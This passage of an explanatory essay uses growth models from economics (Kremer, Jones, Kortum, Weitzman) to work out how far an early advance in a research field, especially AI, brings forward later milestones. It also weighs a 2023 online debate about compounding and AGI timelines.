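How much of a head start carries over depends on what drives progress after the early advance. The simplest models represent all of a field's knowledge as one number, the knowledge stock A, and specify how fast it grows. Economists developed them to explain growth over centuries, but the same equations can describe any field in which existing methods help people find new ones.

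### People, land and inventions

The economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The other is that a larger population has more inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a population twice as large should produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

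Output in the model is

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

where A is technology, p is population, T is land and α is a number between 0 and 1. Land never changes, so we can set T = 1. Output per person is then

y = A · p^(α−1)

which falls as the population rises, because more people share the same land. If α is 2/3, eight times as many people produce only four times as much, and each of them has half as much as before.

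Population grows when output per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. In the simple version the population adjusts instantly, so output per person always equals ȳ and

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, all as poor as their ancestors.

Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Kremer assumes that better technology helps inventors as much as it helps farmers, so inventions raise A by a percentage, not a fixed amount:

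(dA/dt)/A = g · p

Here g is research productivity per person. A 1 percent rise in A raises the population by 1/(1−α) percent, which is 3 percent when α = 2/3. Population therefore grows at the rate

(dp/dt)/p = g/(1−α) · p

When the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, while exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity.

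### A million years of population

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, 0.073 percent from then to 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line also gives a growth rate close to zero at zero population, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population.

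The early population figures rest on archaeology and are very rough. Kremer argues that random errors in them would hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, not create it. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too high, so small populations seem to grow quickly. A harder problem is that an exponential function of the calendar year, with a well-chosen constant, can replace population as the explanation. Kremer doubts that any obvious economic quantity grew like that over the period, but his data alone can't fully distinguish a growth rate that depends on population size from one that depends on the date.

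His other test avoids this problem by comparing societies at the same date. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the Americas came second, with farming and cities. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. The Flinders Islanders had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of the five regions ranking in order of size by luck is 1 in 120.

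Five regions are a small sample, and they differ in more than size. When Kremer adjusted the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it implied 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

Three engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had already fitted a similar curve in 1960. They concluded, presumably in jest, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s. Kremer's explanation is that once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up, so people become richer, and above some income they have fewer children.

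### How much existing knowledge helps

Charles Jones, another economist, objected to the assumption that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The world's population rose quickly after the Second World War, but productivity growth stayed level or fell. He proposed a more general equation, which Kremer also discusses. In its fullest form it is the idea-production function

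dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here L is research effort, θ is its productivity and λ measures how much more a larger effort achieves. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other enough. In Kremer's model, L is the whole population.

The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. Kremer's simple version has φ = 1, so a constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ = 0, a constant effort adds the same amount every year, so percentage growth slows. A field that goes from 1 to 2 to 3, for example, grows by 100 percent and then by 50 percent. Between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps, but percentage growth still slows unless effort increases. Below 0, existing knowledge makes further discoveries harder, as when researchers find the easiest ideas first, which economists call fishing out.

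Kremer argues that φ can't be above 1. If it were 4, the doubling of A since the war would have made technology grow eight times as fast. He gets φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 by combining the long-run population pattern with modern growth rates.

These two versions lead to the same curve as long as population follows technology. With α = 2/3, population is proportional to A³, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(3λ+φ). The exponent is 3 + 1 = 4 in the simple version and 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 in the revised one. In both, the rate of progress depends only on the current knowledge stock, not on the date.

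### Why every later date moves by the same amount

Any rule of this kind has the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is some positive function. Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from level a to level b is

t(a → b) = ∫ₐᵇ dA/f(A)

This depends on the two levels but not on the date at which the climb starts.

Suppose the field is at level a when an unexpected advance lifts it to level b, which it would otherwise have reached δ months later. Without the advance, the field would need δ + t(b → M) months to reach a milestone at level M above b. With it, the field needs only t(b → M). The difference is δ for any such M, so every milestone above b comes δ months earlier and the carry-over is exactly 1.

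The jump puts the field where it would have been δ months later. Because the equation doesn't depend on the calendar date, the field then progresses exactly as it would have from that point. A milestone between a and b comes immediately, so it moves earlier only by the remaining wait, which is less than δ.

The proof does not depend on the shape of f. In the table below, A starts at 1, time is in years, and an advance at the start raises A by 10 percent.

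| Rule | Time to grow from 1 to 1.1 | Date when A = 2, without and with the advance | Date when A = 10, without and with the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows: dA/dt = 1/A | 0.105 | 1.500 and 1.395 | 49.500 and 49.395 |
| A doubles every year | 0.138 | 1.000 and 0.862 | 3.322 and 3.184 |
| Growth is hyperbolic: dA/dt = A² | 0.091 | 0.500 and 0.409 | 0.900 and 0.809 |

The middle row is the 10 percent lift to an exponential curve described earlier, worth 0.138 years, or 1.65 months, at every later date.

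When dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If an early advance raises the starting level to 1.1, the solution is A = 1/(1/1.1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.909. That is 0.091 years earlier, exactly the time that growth from 1 to 1.1 would have taken. At t = 0.9, A is 110 with the advance and 10 without it, but the curve is so steep by then that this elevenfold difference corresponds to a lead of only about a month.

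Every later date still moves equally even if the growth rule changes abruptly. Suppose A doubles every year until it reaches 4, the level at which AI systems can do research themselves, and then doubles every month. The early 10 percent gain moves that threshold from month 24 to month 22.35, and every later milestone also comes 1.65 months earlier. In month 24, A is 3.1 times what it would have been, because it has already had 1.65 monthly doublings, but the gain in time is the same as before the threshold.

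Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a similar feedback loop, with AI systems in place of Kremer's population. Better AI supplies more research labour, which improves AI software, while compute stays fixed. Progress then accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. If research labour is proportional to A, the idea-production function becomes dA/dt = θ · A^(λ+φ), and growth accelerates when λ/(1−φ) is above 1 (taking φ below 1). So r determines whether there is an explosion, but not how far an earlier advance moves it. As long as A is the only thing that changes, an advance worth two weeks brings the explosion forward by two weeks.

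Under exponential growth, a 10 percent gain in technology brings later milestones forward by the same amount of time whenever it comes. Under hyperbolic growth, it brings them forward more if it comes early, because progress is slower then. On Kremer's fitted line, an invention that raised technology by 3.2 percent, enough to feed 10 percent more people, brought later milestones forward by about a century if it came around the year 1, when the world had 170 million people, and by 17 years if it came when the population was one billion. Under both kinds of growth, a given advance moves every later milestone by the same amount.

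### The argument about compounding

This settles much of the argument that followed Conjecture's post of February 2023. The post's graph showed an exponential curve with and without an early lift, and a red line marked the level of the first "lethal" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The lifted curve crossed the line much sooner than the original.

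In the comments on Conjecture's post, Rohin Shah, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase in the graph was worth between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He wrote that compounding adds nothing under exponential growth, so the later dates come sooner by however long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Another commenter similarly noted that the lifted curve in the graph is about twice as high as the other when it reaches AGI, so if the two have the same doubling time, the small early increase must have been a full doubling.

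Shah was right about this, and for other curves besides the exponential. Conjecture had also written that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until a line of research runs out. An S-curve also moves every later date equally if the rate of progress depends only on the current level. Another commenter agreed that Conjecture's graph was no evidence that a small lift brings the date forward by more months than the lift is worth, but thought the claim might hold under a hyperbolic model. The last row of the table shows that it doesn't. A hyperbolic curve changes how many months a 10 percent gain is worth, but that number doesn't grow afterwards.

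Conjecture replied that the graph was a quick version of a whiteboard drawing and was never meant as a model. It was meant to remind people that effects compound and that an action that seems small now may have a large effect later. Conjecture wrote that someone with perfect information would see at the start that the step was big, and that the post was meant to show how hard this is to see. That claim is easier to defend, but it is about people misjudging the size of an advance, and compounding does not support it.

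Conjecture's example was a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, compounding at 20 percent a year. After ten years that is about $12.4 billion, more than if the discovery had come later. Shah asked why one would measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same now and later. Suppose the field already attracts $10 billion, also growing at 20 percent a year. The extra $2 billion then equals one year's growth, and ten years later the field is $12.4 billion richer and still one year ahead. If the same $2 billion came after those ten years, when the field attracted about $62 billion, it would move the field ahead by only about two months. So Conjecture was right that a gain of a fixed size moves the field further ahead if it comes early. But when the money arrived, anyone could calculate the time gained from how long the field would otherwise have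 taken to attract it.

Another part of Conjecture's argument holds. Conjecture warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as negligible, the contributions would add up. Equal shifts do add up, because each advance skips a separate part of the growth. A hundred advances that each bring later milestones forward by three days bring every milestone after them forward by 300 days.

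### When the proof applies

Every later date moves equally only if the rate of progress does not follow an outside schedule. Chips and data centres that arrive on fixed dates, like the data centre in the opening example, limit how far the milestones that need them can move. A commenter defending Christiano's view thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year, a carry-over of 0.5, because investment, computing hardware, training people and building products all take time of their own. Research effort that grows independently of the field's discoveries has a similar effect.

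A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, contrasted two pictures of progress. In the first, advances come at random times and accumulate, so a large one brings every later level closer. In the second, the underlying trend depends only on time and each new technology is a random draw from around it, so a surprisingly good system does not change when later levels arrive. The group's preliminary look at past technologies suggested that a large advance does not alter the percentage rate of later progress. This fits the first picture better, because a return to trend would mean a slowdown after the advance. The commenter warned that the dataset was small and the statistics far from rigorous.

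For every later date to move equally, one number must also be enough to describe the field. If progress depends on both training methods and data quality, a jump in training methods leaves data quality unchanged. The field then has a combination of the two that never occurs on the baseline path, so its later progress is not the baseline curve moved δ months earlier.

Every later date moves equally only if research effort also responds at once. Kremer's simple version assumes this, but he also works through a version in which population takes time to grow. That version needs separate equations for technology and population, because either can be ahead of the other. After a sudden invention, people have the technology of a later date but not yet the population that would have come with it. Progress is slower than it would have been at that later date, so the milestones arrive earlier by less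 than δ. AI laboratories likewise need time to hire people and raise money after an advance.

The proof assumes that the advance brings the field to a level it would have reached δ months later through ordinary progress, and that progress then continues at the usual rate for that level. Of the proof's conditions, this seems the most likely to fail, because the early idea was part of the progress that others were going to make. Once it has been found, the equation holds only if they find something equally useful instead.

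Suppose the technology level A doubles every year, an idea raises it by 10 percent, and a rival would have found the same idea six months later. The field is 10 percent ahead of the baseline path for those six months. On the baseline path, the rival then raises A by the same 10 percent, and the two paths are identical from that day. The early idea is therefore an isolated advance, and later milestones arrive no sooner. If the 10 percent lead had lasted, each would have arrived 1.65 months earlier.

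Under hyperbolic growth, a little of the gain remains because research ran faster during those six months. With dA/dt = A² and A = 1 at the start, A reaches infinity about 0.55 months earlier, so a six-month head start has a carry-over of 0.09. The commenter who hoped a hyperbolic curve would help was right to that extent.

Shah's rule, which asks how long the field would need to make "an equal amount" of progress, is therefore correct if rivals go on to find something of equal value. It overstates the gain if they would have found the same idea a little later and now find nothing in its place. For a method like RLHF, which Christiano thought others were bound to adopt, the gain depends on what the people who would have developed it did with the time they saved.

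## When research effort grows on its own schedule

An early advance moves every later date by the same number of months only if research effort depends on how far the field has got. If effort instead grows with the calendar, because universities turn out more researchers each year and investors have committed money for years ahead, the advance changes what the field knows but not how many people work in it next year. The head start then shrinks with each later milestone.

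### Counting the effort saved

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and that number doubles every year. An early advance brings the field to a level it would otherwise have reached six months later. This saves about 60 researcher-years of work (more than 50, because the number of researchers grows during those six months), and the field stays 60 researcher-years ahead from then on. Three years later the field has 800 researchers, who do that much work in about four weeks, so advances then come only about four weeks early.

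The idea-production function, dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ, gives the same result in general. Dividing both sides by A^φ puts knowledge on one side and effort on the other:

A^(−φ) dA = θ · L^λ dt

The sum of the left-hand side between two levels of A depends only on those levels, so raising A from one to the other takes a fixed total of L^λ, whenever the work happens. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) solves the equation this way to estimate its parameters from data.

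An advance with a head start of δ saves the effort that the field would have spent in the next δ months. A milestone due at time T comes earlier by G, where the effort spent in the last G months before T equals the effort saved:

∫ L^λ dt from T − G to T = ∫ L^λ dt from 0 to δ

For small gains this is approximately

time gained ≈ head start × (effort then / effort later)^λ

where "then" is the time of the advance. Like the equal-shift proof, the formula assumes that rivals who would have found the idea find something equally useful instead. The table gives the exact gains for a six-month head start with λ = 1.

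| Milestone due in | Effort constant | Effort doubles every year | Effort halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.0 months | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 2 years | 6.0 months | 1.9 months | 13.4 months |
| 3 years | 6.0 months | 0.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 5 years | 6.0 months | 0.2 months | 40.5 months |

When effort doubles every year, carry-over falls from about 0.67 at one year to 0.04 at five. The approximate formula gives 3 months at one year instead of 4 because effort grows substantially during the head start. A smaller λ slows the decline. If λ is 0.5 because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the milestone due in two years comes 3.4 months early.

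In a shrinking field, the head start from an early advance grows, because the remaining researchers would have needed longer and longer to do the work it saved. If a field of 100 researchers shrinks by half every year, it will do only about 144 more researcher-years of work in total, so without the advance it would never reach a milestone that needs 150. An advance with an initial head start of six months saves about 42 of the 150, and the field then reaches the milestone in just under two years.

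Compute grows on its own schedule, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year. If compute for experiments grew as fast and nothing else limited research, a six-month head start would bring forward a milestone due in two years by only 17 days.

### When part of the effort follows results

Few fields grow purely by the calendar. A more realistic rule lets effort respond to the state of knowledge as well:

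L = L₀ · e^(nt) · A^β

Here n is the rate at which effort would grow even if knowledge stood still, and β measures how strongly effort responds to better methods. Putting this into the idea-production function gives

dA/dt = θ · L₀^λ · e^(λnt) · A^(φ+λβ)

This is the earlier equation with φ replaced by φ + λβ and with effort growing at the rate n. The power of A still stays entirely on the left-hand side, so it doesn't affect the time gained, which shrinks at a rate of λn a year whatever β is.

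How much a head start shrinks depends on how much of the growth in effort would have happened anyway. Suppose effort doubles every year, λ is 1, and half of that growth, in logarithmic terms, is a response to the field's own progress. The outside part is then 41 percent a year, and a six-month head start shrinks to 3.4 months after two years, compared with 1.9 months if all the growth came from outside. If n is zero, the head start doesn't shrink, which is the equal shift in Kremer's model.

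### What φ decides

The time gained from an early advance doesn't depend on φ. Even if researchers find the easiest ideas first, the field has to do the harder work that follows with or without the early advance, so the advance still saves the same amount of effort. This fishing out does shrink the lead in percentage terms. With φ = −1 and constant effort, a 10 percent lead at the start falls to 0.1 percent by the time A has grown tenfold. But progress is by then so slow that gaining 0.1 percent takes as long as gaining 10 percent did at the start. Fishing out alone therefore doesn't make a head start vanish, though effort that grows on an outside schedule does.

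φ does determine how fast a field grows for a given growth in effort. Charles Jones showed in 1995 that if φ is below 1 and effort grows at a steady rate n, the knowledge stock settles into growth at the rate

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, which is set outside the model. If that number stops rising, the growth rate falls towards zero.

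φ affects the growth rate, so it also affects how many months of growth a given percentage gain equals. In the next table, effort doubles every year, λ is 1, and the field has settled into steady growth when an early idea raises A by 10 percent.

| φ | Growth of A per year | Head start from a 10 percent gain | Time gained at a milestone due in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fourfold | 0.8 months | 0.2 months |
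| 0 | twofold | 1.7 months | 0.4 months |
| −2 | 26 percent | 5.0 months | 1.5 months |

The same 10 percent gain equals six times as many months of progress in the last row as in the first, because the slower field would have needed six times as long to make it. The carry-over is between 0.25 and 0.3 in every row, and varies slightly because larger head starts include more of the growth in effort.

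### How much harder ideas are getting

Jones saw research effort keep growing without faster productivity growth. In the equation, this could happen because extra researchers get in each other's way and so add little (a small λ), or because each further percentage gain takes more work than the last (a small φ). Both probably contribute.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using economy-wide US productivity since 1930. Their figures imply that a given percentage gain in productivity takes about 41 times as much research as it did in 1930. They also imply that φ is −2.1 if λ is 1, and −1.4 if λ is 0.75. In the second case, every doubling of productivity makes the next 1 percent gain about five times as hard.

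Some people blame falling research productivity on worse institutions rather than harder problems. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calculated in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) that if institutions explained everything, restoring those of the 1930s would make productivity grow by about 40 percent a year, which he found implausible. But he thinks Bloom and colleagues probably overestimate the growth in the number of researchers, and so make ideas look harder to find than they are.

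Erdil and colleagues refitted the same kind of equation to US data from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three would for estimating λ and φ separately. Their best fit has λ = 1.3 and φ = −4.4, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. They could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. That is hard to believe, but if it were true, a head start would never shrink, however fast effort grew.

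The returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), are easier to estimate than λ or φ separately, because in a steadily growing field r is the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of effort. Productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year and research effort by 5.2 percent, so r is about 0.27. The refitted equation gives 0.25, and Bloom and colleagues' figures give 0.32. Growth theorists often use r for this reason, but r alone does not determine how long a head start lasts. Suppose effort doubles every year and r is 1.5. After two years, a six-month head start is worth 2.6 months if λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, but 1.0 month if λ is 1.5 and φ is 0.

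λ matters less than it might for the US economy because the number of researchers grew by only about 4.3 percent a year. If λ is 0.75, the time gained from an advance would halve roughly every 21 years.

### Estimates for software and AI

In software, research effort has sometimes grown much faster than that. Erdil and colleagues estimated the equation for five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have updated and tested since 2013. They measured knowledge by the reduction in computing needed for a given strength of play, and effort by the number of tests volunteers' computers completed each day. For each of the other four, they had only one average rate of improvement, so they started from a deliberately vague guess about the parameters and updated it. They measured effort there by counting the people who had published on the subject.

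| Field | φ | r | Time for effort to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.52 (standard error 0.07) | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | about 3 years |
| Computer vision | 0.02 (−3.1 to 0.8) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | about 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.02 (−2.9 to 0.8) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | about 18 months |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 0.35 (−1.9 to 0.9) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | about 8 years |
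| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | −0.29 (−4.0 to 0.7) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 9 to 10 years |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. The last column is calculated from the growth rates, and when λ = 1 it is also how long the gain from an early advance takes to halve. In computer vision that is about 13 months, so a one-year head start would shrink to roughly six months after one year and to under a month after four.

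These estimates are uncertain. The central values of φ for computer vision and reinforcement learning are almost exactly 0, which was the middle of the starting guess, so the data have hardly changed them. λ is just as uncertain. Its interval for computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6, so the gain might halve in two months or in nearly four years. The choice of measure also matters, because the number of people writing about a subject may grow much faster than the number advancing it. Experiments also used increasing amounts of computing over the same years, and if that drove part of the progress, the equation overstates how much researchers contributed.

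Erdil and colleagues point out that, even for Stockfish, research effort may respond to how promising a subject looks. If so, part of the growth in the last column is a response to results, and head starts last longer than those doubling times imply.

Newer work has mostly been about whether r is above 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates in Forethought's model of automated research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Erdil and colleagues' study as the most detailed so far on software and calls the evidence for such acceleration inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*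 (2026) lists easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data.

These estimates are of little use for working out how fast a head start fades today, which depends on λ and on how much research effort grows for reasons other than better AI. Under full automation, with AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of machines, effort would grow only as AI improved, so n would be zero and any remaining lead would stop shrinking. For example, a six-month head start that had shrunk to two weeks by then would stay at two weeks.

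### What a year of research is worth

Two calculations of the value of research to the whole economy make the assumption about later effort easy to see. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Lawrence Summers and Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) imagined that all innovation stops for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. Every later level of productivity then arrives a year late, so one year's innovation makes the economy richer by a year's growth in every later year.

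US income per person grows by an average of 1.8 percent a year, research and development costs 2.7 percent of GDP, and Jones and Summers discount future benefits at 5 percent a year. With these figures, a dollar of research is worth (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or about $13. The economics blog Marginal Revolution compared the gain to learning to rotate crops, which raises harvests permanently.

Davidson borrowed much of their method, but he added a little research in one year and left the amount in every later year unchanged. In his model the percentage gain in income then shrinks towards zero, because the extra research finds some of the easier ideas that later researchers would otherwise have found.

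The percentage gain from extra research can shrink while the lead in time stays the same. In Davidson's rough calculation, spending an extra 1 percent of GDP on research, about half a year's worth, raises incomes by 0.5 percent. If the number of researchers stays constant, the gain halves after 15 years, again after another 30, and again after another 60. Growth slows at the same rate, so the economy stays half a year ahead. If a rising share of people go into research and keep growth steady, the gain halves every 15 years, so the lead falls to three months after 15 years and six weeks after 30. Davidson gives a similar example of his own, in which the economy does twice as much research by the time it reaches some later technology and so reaches it a quarter of a year early instead of half a year.

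His main model lies between the two cases. Research takes 2.3 percent of world output today, 6 percent in 2100 and eventually 30 percent, while the population rises from 7.9 to 11 billion. Under the effort-saved formula with λ at 0.75, an advance worth a year today would be worth about four and a half months in 2100 and about six weeks once research reaches its final share, some six centuries from now. In Jones and Summers's thought experiment, it would still be worth a year.

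The two calculations are consistent because they make different assumptions about research spending. Jones and Summers assume that a one-year pause in innovation delays all later spending as well as ideas, so the number of researchers is also a year behind. Davidson assumes that the spending schedule stays the same. But for research in 1800, he makes the same assumption as Jones and Summers, because a discovery then could feed more people and show that research was worth funding. He reasons that if there were 100 researchers at the time, one more for a year would have brought every later level of technology forward by a hundredth of a year.

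In a separate calculation, Jones and Summers estimate what additional research is worth when effort grows at a rate set outside the model. They let the number of researchers grow by 2 percent a year, like the US labour force, and raise it permanently by a small percentage. An extra dollar then returns about $9 if φ is 0 and $3.70 if φ is 0.75. The return is lower when past discoveries help more because the model has to match the growth that actually happened. A higher φ therefore requires a lower λ, which means that additional researchers achieve less.

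Davidson's assumption seems to fit a single early idea in AI better. The idea may arrive six months early, but next year's graduates and the data centres already under construction will not, unless the idea leads someone to spend more. In a whole economy, the choice of assumption matters only over decades. With φ at 0 and researchers increasing by 2 percent a year, a one-year lead takes 38 years to shrink to six months. In a field where effort doubles every year for outside reasons, the same lead shrinks to six months in little more than a year.

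## Fixed pools of ideas and the ceiling on progress

The idea-production function represents everything a field knows as one number, so any early rise in that number saves later work. If ideas are instead separate items in a pool, finding one early may save much less.

### Ten ideas left

Suppose a field of 100 researchers has ten ideas left to find, and each takes 100 researcher-years. If ten groups of ten each work on one idea, the field finds all ten in ten years. Now suppose someone outside the field finds one of them today, so the field gets it without doing any of the work.

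If the researchers are specialists who can't do each other's work, the other nine ideas still arrive after ten years, because the group whose problem is already solved can't help the others. If researchers can switch freely, all 100 share the remaining 900 researcher-years of work and finish in nine years instead of ten. The free idea arrives ten years early and the last idea arrives one year early, so the carry-over is 0.1.

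Suppose instead that the whole field works on one idea at a time and finds one a year. The free idea saves a year of work, so every idea due after it arrives a year earlier. If the free idea was due in year 4, its head start is four years, and the one-year gain for the ideas due in years 5 to 10 is a carry-over of 0.25. If it was due in year 1, its head start is one year and the carry-over is 1.

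An idea that arrives early because people worked on it first saves no time overall. If researchers spend a year on the fourth of ten ideas before starting the first three, those three each arrive a year late and the last six arrive when they would have anyway.

### The best draw so far

That field needs every idea in its pool, whereas a factory needs only the best process anyone has found. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as a series of random draws from possible techniques, with producers using the best one drawn so far. Kortum wanted to explain why US patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply.

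Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) gives the simplest version, in which researchers draw from a pool of undiscovered techniques that never changes. The Kth draw is the best so far with probability 1/K, since each of the K draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of improvements after K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is about 7.5 after 1,000 draws and 14.4 after a million. A field therefore needs ever more researchers to keep improvements coming at a steady rate.

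Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares finding better ideas to setting weather records. In an unchanging climate, the chance that the Kth day of measurements sets a new record is 1/K. He shows the same formula holds for almost any distribution from which ideas are drawn, even one with an upper limit on their quality.

The size of each improvement depends on the distribution that ideas are drawn from. To match steady productivity growth, Kortum needed improvements whose average percentage size stays constant, and he proved that only a Pareto distribution gives them. In that distribution, the chance that a draw is better than q is q^(−β), and the best of K draws grows in proportion to K^(1/β). Kortum notes that estimates from economic data generally put 1/β below 0.1. Doubling all the research ever done would then raise productivity by about 7 percent at most.

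Suppose a field has made 1,000 draws, makes 1,000 more each year, and has a β of 10. A lucky researcher then draws an idea that only one draw in 2,000 would match. The field would typically need about 2,000 draws to find an idea that good, so it has arrived about a year early. It is about 7 percent better than the typical best idea after 1,000 draws.

| Years later | Total draws | Typical best without the lucky idea (today = 1) | Chance that the lucky idea, at 1.07, still leads |
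|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.07 | 61% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1.15 | 22% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 1.26 | 1% |

We can see what happens after the lead ends by comparing two hypothetical copies of the field, one with the lucky idea and one without, in which everyone else makes the same draws in the same order. The state of the art in the first copy is the better of the lucky idea and the best other draw. Once another draw beats the lucky idea, both copies have the same state of the art. Milestones up to the lucky idea's level come early, but both copies reach the higher ones at the same time, so the carry-over for those is 0.

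The lead typically lasts until the total number of draws has doubled. That takes a year here, but a field that has worked at a constant pace for twenty years would need about twenty more. If effort has long doubled every year, the total also doubles every year, so the same luck again gives a lead of about a year.

If we ignore luck, Kortum's model is a special case of the idea-production function. A is proportional to K^(1/β), so dA/dt is proportional to L · A^(1−β), where L is the number of draws per year. This makes λ equal to 1 and φ equal to 1 − β, or −9 in the example. But the two models differ on the effect of an early advance. In the idea-production function, a 7 percent rise in A puts the field where another 1,000 draws would have put it, so at a constant pace of draws, every later level comes a year sooner. In Kortum's model, a lucky idea that raises A by the same amount doesn't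 add to the number of draws, so no level above it comes sooner. Both models fit the same history of effort and productivity, so we can't use estimates of φ to determine which is right.

### Steps on a ladder

In other growth models, the search for each idea begins from the last one. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the best-known of these in 1992. In their model, each innovation multiplies the level of technology by a fixed factor, such as 1.1, and nobody can look for the fourth innovation until someone has found the third. If innovations take a year each on average and the third arrives six months early, the search for the fourth and every later search also start six months early, which is an equal shift.

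An early advance may bring forward only later versions of the same product. In the model in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, 1989), each of many products improves in its own series of steps, which come at random, so some products get ahead of others. An early step for one product would not change the dates for the rest.

*Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, changes his simple search so that each advance builds on the last. According to the note, researchers who always draw from the same pool of ideas fail to keep up with progress. In reality, researchers learn from the state of the art and aim at techniques that earlier researchers would hardly have thought of. The note therefore lets the worst possible draw rise in proportion to the current best.

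Suppose the worst draw is always half as good as the current best, with β still 10 and 1,000 draws a year. Each draw then beats the current best with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the field makes about one improvement a year indefinitely, averaging about 11 percent each. Under this assumption, a lucky idea that raises the state of the art by 7 percent also raises the quality of every later draw by 7 percent. The gain equals about eight and a half months of progress, and every higher milestone arrives that much sooner on average.

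In Kortum's published model, the pool can also improve, but according to the note, the rate of improvement depends on how much research people do. A lucky idea adds no research, so it would have no lasting effect even in an improving pool. An early idea can have a lasting effect only if researchers learn more from a success than from the failures that came before it.

### Ideas as ingredients

New ideas can also come from combining existing ones. In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled research on the work of a plant-breeding station, which crosses existing varieties to get new ones. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so it adds more possible pairs when the pool of ideas is already large. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more, while an idea added to a pool of 100 adds 100.

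Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, explain the Industrial Revolution with a model of combining goods. People modify a good or combine up to four, and each attempt has a small fixed chance of producing something better. The number of goods barely changes for thousands of years and then takes off, without any special cause in eighteenth-century England. They adjusted the model to fit world output since the year 1, but the fit is weak evidence for combination in particular, because hyperbolic growth of the kind Kremer described has the same shape.

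Suppose a field has 100 methods and finds ten more a year by pairing them. One extra method found early adds about 2 percent to the number of pairs, so the field finds 0.2 more methods a year. If a rival would have found that method six months later anyway, the field has gained only 0.1 of a method by then, or about four days of progress. Every later milestone comes about four days sooner, so only 0.02 of the six-month lead carries over. If nobody else would ever have found the method or a substitute, later milestones would come about five weeks sooner.

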